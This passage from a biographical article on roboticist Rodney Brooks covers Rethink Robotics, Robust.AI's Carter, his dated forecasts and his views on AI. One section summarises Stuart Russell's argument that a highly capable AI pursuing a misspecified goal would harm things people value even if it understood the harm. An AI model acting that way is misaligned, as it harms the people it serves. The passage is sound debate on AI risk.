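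At $25,000, Baxter interested only factories that already had robots, and they kept asking for the precision they were used to. Rethink built Sawyer to provide it, but Sawyer's gearbox was uneven too, and the engineers spent another two years on the problem they had changed the gears to avoid. Brooks regrets letting himself be talked out of the original plan, although he now thinks $5,000 would have been a more realistic price.

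When Rethink looked for a buyer, every group of investors included Chinese money. Bankers warned against these deals because the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block foreign purchases on security grounds. Brooks says that one of the last two bidders pushed out the other, withdrew when Rethink had run out of cash, and then bought the assets for a thirtieth of what it had offered a week earlier.

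Outside analysts put more of the blame on the robots. *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, quotes Maeder calling the spring-loaded joints "probably not the best idea in the world". The joints saved money on hardware but needed expensive software to compensate for them, and Rethink could not replace them without starting again. Rapid-Line, a metal fabricator in Michigan, bought two Baxters to load and unload its machines. The robots missed their marks, and staff spent a lot of time troubleshooting. Customers also cared less than Rethink expected about how quickly they could retrain a robot, because manufacturers seldom rearrange their production lines. A container plant in Alabama was happy with its Sawyer but had to get a gripper from a local machine shop, because the robot's closed design made it hard to add other companies' parts.

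Universal Robots sold a conventional rigid arm that stopped when its sensors detected a bump, and other companies could easily make accessories for it. Its robots started at close to $50,000, well above either price for Sawyer, but sold far better.

In both accounts, factories wanted precision that Rethink struggled to supply. Although the failed sale explains why nobody rescued the company, it doesn't explain why Rethink needed rescuing. Its chief executive, Scott Eckert, said at the time that cash was low after disappointing sales, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Pioneering creator of collaborative 'cobots' Rethink Robotics shuts down* (2018). Maeder also says the preferred Chinese buyer withdrew because it feared the committee might object, not because of an official refusal.

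Brooks's claim that a much cheaper robot would have found customers who didn't need precision may be right, but Rethink never sold such a robot, so nobody knows. For the factories that Rethink ended up selling to, Universal's success at a higher price makes the analysts' explanation more convincing. Brooks had seen the risk by 2012, when he conceded in a talk that Baxter was a poor choice for precise work and called it "an unknown question" whether customers would accept safety and quick retraining as the things to measure.

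The German automation company Hahn Group, which had distributed Sawyer, bought Rethink's patents and other intellectual property, and Universal hired more than 20 of Rethink's former employees. Rethink later became part of United Robotics Group, which relaunched it in the United States in September 2024 with a new arm, a mobile robot and a combination of the two. Its former chief executive, Julia Astrid Riemenschneider, told Demaitre (2025) for *Rethink Robotics shuts down — again* that these were another company's products under Rethink's name and weren't ready for sale. The group's investors withdrew their money, and the relaunched company closed in 2025. Its failure is not evidence about Baxter, because Baxter's designers did not create the new robots.

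### Robust.AI

After Rethink closed, Brooks said he would never start another company, but by June 2019 he was chief technology officer of Robust.AI. The other founders were the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (chief executive), Anthony Jules (chief operating officer), Mohamed Amer (chief science officer) and Henrik Christensen, a robotics professor at the University of California, San Diego. The venture capital firm Playground Global led the first funding round.

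The founders planned to sell software that would give other companies' robots some common sense. Christensen gave the example of a robot that can't tell whether an object is a bed or a couch. If it knows it is in a living room, it should guess couch. Marcus said the software would combine deep learning with symbolic AI. The project was surprising for Brooks, given his earlier doubts about adding symbolic reasoning to reactive robots.

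During the Covid-19 pandemic, the company turned to robots that disinfect surfaces, as Winn (2026) recounts in *Helping robots fit into the human workplace*. In 2022 it introduced Carter, a mobile warehouse robot that looks like a utility cart. Jules is now chief executive.

Carter drives itself between workers and shelves, but anyone can redirect it by its handlebar. The handlebar senses how hard a person pushes or pulls, and the motors add force, so one hand is enough to move a loaded cart. Its wheels let it move in any direction, including sideways. Workers can also direct it with gestures or a touch screen. Brooks emphasizes that Robust.AI has no remote operators who step in when a robot can't proceed, so the people nearby have to be able to move it.

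Carter's software has reactive behaviors at the bottom, planners above them and a further level that divides the work into missions. This is close to the three-layer design that Gat described in 1998. Carter depends on a map. Its cameras face four directions and locate it to within 5 cm, ten times a second. Brooks's 2025 slides describe mapping a site of 258,000 square feet (about 24,000 m²) in three hours. Behavior-based systems, the method he developed at MIT, are one of 13 entries in his list of the company's AI tools. He still uses them, but no longer as an alternative to world models.

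The best-known customer is DHL Supply Chain, which tested Carter in 2024 and put it to work late that year. Customers start paying only when the robots meet agreed targets, according to an April 2025 release on Business Wire. Carter raised order-picking productivity by more than 60% on its first day at a DHL site in Las Vegas, according to the same release. According to Robotics 24/7's *DHL Supply Chain announces alliance with Robust.AI for logistics automation in Mexico*, the two companies announced a five-year alliance in Mexico in December 2025, the improvement there so far was 30%, and DHL planned to use hundreds of Carters across the Americas in the coming years.

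The company's own list, *Robust.AI in the News*, adds the logistics firm Saddle Creek as a customer, Foxconn as a manufacturing partner and Aptiv as a partner in developing new robots. By November 2026, Carters were in use in warehouses and factories. The productivity figures come from a seller and its customer and depend heavily on how efficient a site was beforehand, so the gap between Las Vegas and Mexico is not surprising. The payment terms are somewhat better evidence, because Robust.AI loses money if the robots don't perform.

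### Brooks's three laws of robotics

In a blog post, *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks set out what he had learned from selling robots:

1. A robot's appearance makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is, and the robot has to keep that promise or slightly exceed it.
2. Robots that share a space with people must not take away people's ability to act, especially when the robots fail.
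3. A technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time, and about ten more years for each further 9.

Brooks uses the Roomba as his example of a robot whose appearance matches its abilities. It is a low disk that doesn't look as if it could climb stairs or clean windows, and it can't do either. Baxter, which he doesn't discuss there, is a harder case. A factory manager who sees a robot arm probably expects it to be as precise as other robot arms. If so, Baxter broke the first law, because it was less precise.

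Brooks illustrates his second law with hospital delivery robots that block nurses rushing a patient to treatment. Carter's handlebar is a direct response to this kind of problem.

The third law is the easiest to check. Another 9 of reliability makes a large difference to the customer, because a robot that does 200 jobs a day fails about once every five days at 99.9% and about once every 50 days at 99.99%. The Roomba fits the law, since it went on sale some 16 years after Brooks published his layered control system. But series elastic actuators were developed in the mid-1990s, well over ten years before Baxter, and still weren't precise enough for many factories, so time isn't sufficient, though it may be necessary. The law's figures are a rule of thumb from Brooks's own career, not survey results. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) puts the preceding stage,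 from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, at ten to twenty years.

Sales are a demanding test of whether a robot works without expert help, but a poor way to compare technical ideas, because customers judge the whole product, including its price and support. The Roomba might have sold just as well with another control program that fitted in 512 bytes. Rethink's failure is evidence against springy joints for precise factory work, but not against robots that work beside people. By the time Rethink closed, Universal had sold 25,000 collaborative arms, none with springs in the joints.

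## Honors, present role and public views on AI

In 1991, long before he had a successful product, Brooks won the Computers and Thought Award, which the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence gives to outstanding young researchers. His papers against world models appeared the same year. The National Academy of Sciences page about him dates the award to 1981, but that is a misprint, since he finished his doctorate that year and MIT CSAIL gives 1991. The National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2004.

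Brooks's later awards mostly recognize robots that people use. The US robotics industry's trade association gave him its Engelberger Award for leadership in 2014. In 2023 the engineering society IEEE awarded him its Founders Medal for leadership in researching and commercializing autonomous robots. The same year he became a fellow of the Computer History Museum for advancing robotics and considering what it means for humanity, according to the museum's *2023 Fellow Award Ceremony* (2023). His former student Cynthia Breazeal presented the award and recalled that he used to ask his students how much computing power they thought a fly had. The National Academy of Sciences elected him in 2025.

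Brooks is an emeritus professor at MIT and no longer has a research group or students there. He is chief technology officer of Robust.AI and is writing a book that he calls his magnum opus, though he tells readers of his MIT page not to expect it soon. He also writes long essays on his blog, including *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, posted on November 8, 2026. Most of his public views on AI come from this blog. His honors are a good reason to take him seriously on robots, but none of them were for forecasting or building language models.

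### Performance and competence

Brooks set out his main complaint about AI forecasts in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, a September 2017 essay that was partly a response to claims that robots would soon take over most jobs that require someone to be physically present. In a passage reprinted in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), he asked how many robots were already doing one such job and how many realistic demonstrations there had been, and answered zero to both.

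The best known of the seven errors he describes is mistaking performance for competence. When a person does one thing well, others can guess what else that person can do, because human abilities tend to come together. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can surely also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether it is edible. An image-labeling program of 2017 could produce the same caption but answer neither question, so observers who judged it as they would a person greatly overestimated it. Similarly, ACRONYM could tell one type of jet from another but contained no information about what an aircraft is for.

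Brooks's argument is a good reason not to infer broad ability from a single result, but his example is out of date. Today's chatbots answer the Frisbee questions easily, without special programming. The argument also doesn't help predict how quickly broad ability will develop.

Brooks has kept using it. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025), he blamed enthusiasm for generative AI on the same mistake and on a tendency to treat new technology as magic. He thought fluent language had misled people about chatbots as a human shape misleads them about robots.

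### Could AI threaten humanity?

Brooks has long rejected warnings that AI might destroy humanity, partly because of timing. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto* (2017), he described the simple AI that worked in real disasters such as Fukushima, and predicted that no AI system would have any internal understanding of what benevolent or malevolent means for the next few decades. He worried more about people using AI malevolently, and he criticized proposals to regulate AI research as a remedy for "imagined pitfalls". In the Seven Deadly Sins essay, he also argued that the world would change before superintelligence arrived, because weaker and less hostile machines would come first and people would have time to adapt to them.

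He was equally doubtful about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), he noted that the field's specialist journal had published only 47 papers in about ten years, few of them close to engineering. Thousands of researchers had been working towards human-level AI for 62 years, and he saw no "sudden inflection point". The journal was a poor place to look for one because, by Brooks's own later account, the key paper behind large language models (LLMs) had already appeared in June 2017 and didn't come from the groups that called their work AGI.

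In another argument, which doesn't depend on timing, Brooks holds that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people gave it would also understand that it was causing those people problems.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, answered this in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He agreed that the machine might well be aware of the problems. But if its goal leaves out something that people value, damage to that thing doesn't count against a plan. Skill at reaching a goal is separate from the choice of goal. Russell compared the machine to a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver.

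Russell has the stronger argument in this exchange. Brooks assumes that understanding a harm leads to avoiding it, which often isn't true even of people. But Russell's reply assumes a machine that pursues a fixed goal with great skill, and it doesn't show that anyone is close to building one. Russell also argues that when to start work depends on how long a solution takes. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Brooks expects people to have time to adapt, but this is reassuring only if they use that time to do so.

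### Predictions with dates

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. Brooks wrote that pundits could make wild predictions because nobody held them responsible, and he wanted readers to be able to hold him to his own. He used three labels:

- NET 2028 means that something will happen no earlier than 2028.
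- BY 2028 means that it will happen by 2028.
- NIML means "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

Some forecasts have both a NET and a BY date, which together form a window.

Brooks chose the dates for his predictions by asking how much people still had to invent. Electric cars were relatively easy because manufacturers had been making brakes, seats and windscreen wipers for a century. The hyperloop, a proposed train in a sealed tube, was hard because nobody had demonstrated anything like it, so he marked it NIML ("not in my lifetime"). He also allowed for slow adoption, as with IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet that engineers had defined by 1996. His own rules of thumb would have led him to expect universal use by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried at most about 20% of traffic.

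By July 2026, Brooks had 19 forecasts still open. Five were marked NIML ("not in my lifetime"), and the other 14 had dates from 2030 to 2048. He had just settled seven others early, all dated 2026 to 2028.

One of his best forecasts was that a new "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that papers on it already existed. LLMs fit this well, although Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, admits that he had no idea it would be LLMs and was lucky with the date. He has also recorded forecasts that failed, including one that suborbital tourist flights would take place more than once a week by 2026. One of the two companies in the business has not flown since 2024, and the other paused its program in January 2026.

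### Driverless taxis in 50 cities

In 2018 Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. He meant cars that really drive themselves. Waymo, the leading service, has remote staff who can give a car instructions when it gets stuck, so its cars might not count by that standard.

In July 2026 he relaxed the definition to include services in which a remote operator can intervene, but not those with a safety driver in the front. He then declared the forecast correct about 17 months before the deadline. Waymo operated in three US cities at the start of 2025 and five at the end, and it planned to reach ten by the end of 2026. To prove Brooks wrong, it would have to expand from ten cities to 50 during 2027, when its best previous year would have been a doubling. The only other company he counts, Amazon's Zoox, had small services in Las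 Vegas and San Francisco.

The arithmetic is convincing, and the change of definition worked against Brooks because it made the milestone easier to reach. He still didn't need to make the call early, since he could have waited for the date.

But he didn't apply the relaxed definition to another forecast, which was that no earlier than 2032 a driverless taxi service in one major city would pick people up and drop them off at "arbitrary" locations. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo already had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date, but he didn't count the forecast as a miss because people still help the cars. If he accepts remote help for a service in 50 cities, he should also accept it for a service in one city. He also objects that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. This is a fair objection, since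 those locations aren't arbitrary, but it leaves Waymo much closer to meeting the forecast than the 2032 date suggested.

The human help is important. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests came in faster than its staff could answer them. Stopped Waymos blocked intersections. A taxi with a driver does not have this problem. The cost of remote staff also affects whether the business can make money, which was Brooks's original test.

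### Grading his own work

In January 2025 Brooks added a category he calls "hemming and hawing" for cases where something looks like an achievement he had predicted for much later, but isn't what people had promised. The distinction can be real, as the power cut showed, but it is a problem that Brooks himself writes the forecast, decides what was promised and grades the result.

The wording of most forecasts also protects him. Of the 43 entries in the 2018 tables, only nine include a BY date. A NET forecast can fail if something happens too soon, but not if it happens too late. Brooks said that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and he counts this as correct even though their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He himself calls the date "probably wildly optimistic". Someone who had written "not before 2050" would have the same score on that entry so far. Probabilities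 for each year, with fixed definitions and an outside judge, would be more informative.

Brooks says he has never altered the text of his forecasts, but one date differs between his posts. The original post dated the first driverless taxi service in a major city no earlier than 2022, while both of his 2026 posts give no earlier than 2021. This may well be a copying error, but it shows why an independent record would help.

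Brooks's forecasts are still more useful than most commentary on technology because they were specific and public, and he has revisited them every year. They were also more accurate than the industry's own. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars, mostly by executives. By his count, none of the 18 that were due by the end of 2025 had come true.

His undated warnings are harder to score. In January 2024 he wrote that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be imminent (Hiltzik, 2024, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*). Sixteen months later he wrote that big technology companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on generative AI.

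### Four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks explained why he predicts such late dates. He argued that forecasters go wrong when they jump between four processes that run at different speeds: research, hype, deployment at scale, and economy-wide change.

Brooks uses neural networks as his example of slow research. The first mathematical model of a neuron dates from 1943, and the version that became standard dates from 1960. Deep networks overtook other image-labeling methods in 2012, and LLMs took another decade. Hype moves much faster. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents, but a year later most AI advertisements on buses were for them.

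Brooks thinks even software usually needs 20 years or more to spread widely, because businesses have to change how they work. Linux, a free operating system, dates from 1991, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Hardware takes even longer. In 1987 he saw a talk about a self-driving car on a German freeway, and he first rode in a forerunner of today's Waymos in 2012.

This part of his thinking owes the most to running companies, and it explains why a technology can be impressive in a demonstration and still sell poorly. It fits chatbots less well, since hundreds of millions of people were using them within three years of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Brooks could reply that businesses may still take decades to reorganize around them. But his 20-year figure comes from software that people had to install and learn, while chatbot users have to do little more than ask a question in plain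 English.

### Humanoid robots

In March 2025 Brooks added five forecasts that run to January 1, 2036. In one, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared to human hands, and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous for people to be near unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems.

Companies train these robots mainly on recordings of people doing tasks. Brooks thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing, because the training ignores forces and inertia, or tries to cancel them out. He says this training reduces robots to "characters in video games". He is confident of this for the next ten years, but less sure of his further argument that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

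Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot that loses power may fall on someone. At Rethink, a robot's heavy arm could drop on a worker when the power was cut, so Brooks's engineers designed a circuit that used current from the unpowered motors as a brake. Nobody has an equivalent for a robot that is falling over. Manufacturers can make humanoids lighter, but lighter robots can't carry much or hold up an elderly person getting out of bed.

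Brooks has direct experience relevant to this claim, as he began building a humanoid in 1992 and later sold robots that worked within reach of people. Other researchers share at least some of his doubts. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October 2026 report in MIT Technology Review, describes leading systems as able to perform complex tasks they have seen before but very likely to fail at anything outside their training. Jonathan Hurst of the robot maker Agility Robotics said the idea that more data will fix this is fundamentally flawed. As some evidence against these doubts, the same report describes a model from the startup Physical Intelligence that nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not been trained on.

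Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in January 2026 that humanoids would match human ability that year. Brooks looks much closer to the truth so far, but "pathetic" is not a measurable standard, so judging his prediction in 2036 will depend on how the word is interpreted.

### Large language models

Brooks predicts that models that can explain which data led to which output will be the key to LLM deployments that are not annoying, dangerous or stupid. He also expects companies to surround LLMs with mechanisms that keep them "boxed in", and to compete mainly on those mechanisms. He reasons that an LLM learns which word is likely to come next, so it produces something that sounds like an answer. When he first used ChatGPT, for work on a compiler, it gave him detailed instructions for calling library functions that didn't exist. In January 2026 he added that more training doesn't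 necessarily make things better, but boxing things in does.

Mathematics is a severe test of this, because a proof that only sounds right is worthless. Proof checkers, programs that check every logical step of a proof, are a good example of the kind of mechanism Brooks had in mind. A reader can trust a proof that passes without tracing it back to the model's training data, which supports the second part of his forecast and counts against the first. But a checker can only accept or reject a proof that the model has already produced, so the models need to improve as well as the boxes.

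In software, similarly, Brooks's ordinary programming tools exposed the error early by reporting that the invented library functions didn't exist when he tried to call them. In January 2026 he cited the rapid improvement of coding assistants over the previous year or so as an example of successful boxing in, and called it real progress in a "narrow" field. He also noted that Google's Gemini now gives citations with links. A link lets a reader check a claim but doesn't show which training data led the model to make it, so this too is better evidence for the second part of his forecast than for the first.

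Brooks's career is a weaker guide to LLMs than to humanoid robots. His rule that each extra 9 of reliability takes about ten years comes from machines that have to work every time in uncontrolled environments. A model trying to prove a theorem only has to succeed once, and it can fail any number of times without putting anyone at risk. His experience is more relevant when an LLM acts on systems that other people use, because a failed attempt can do damage.
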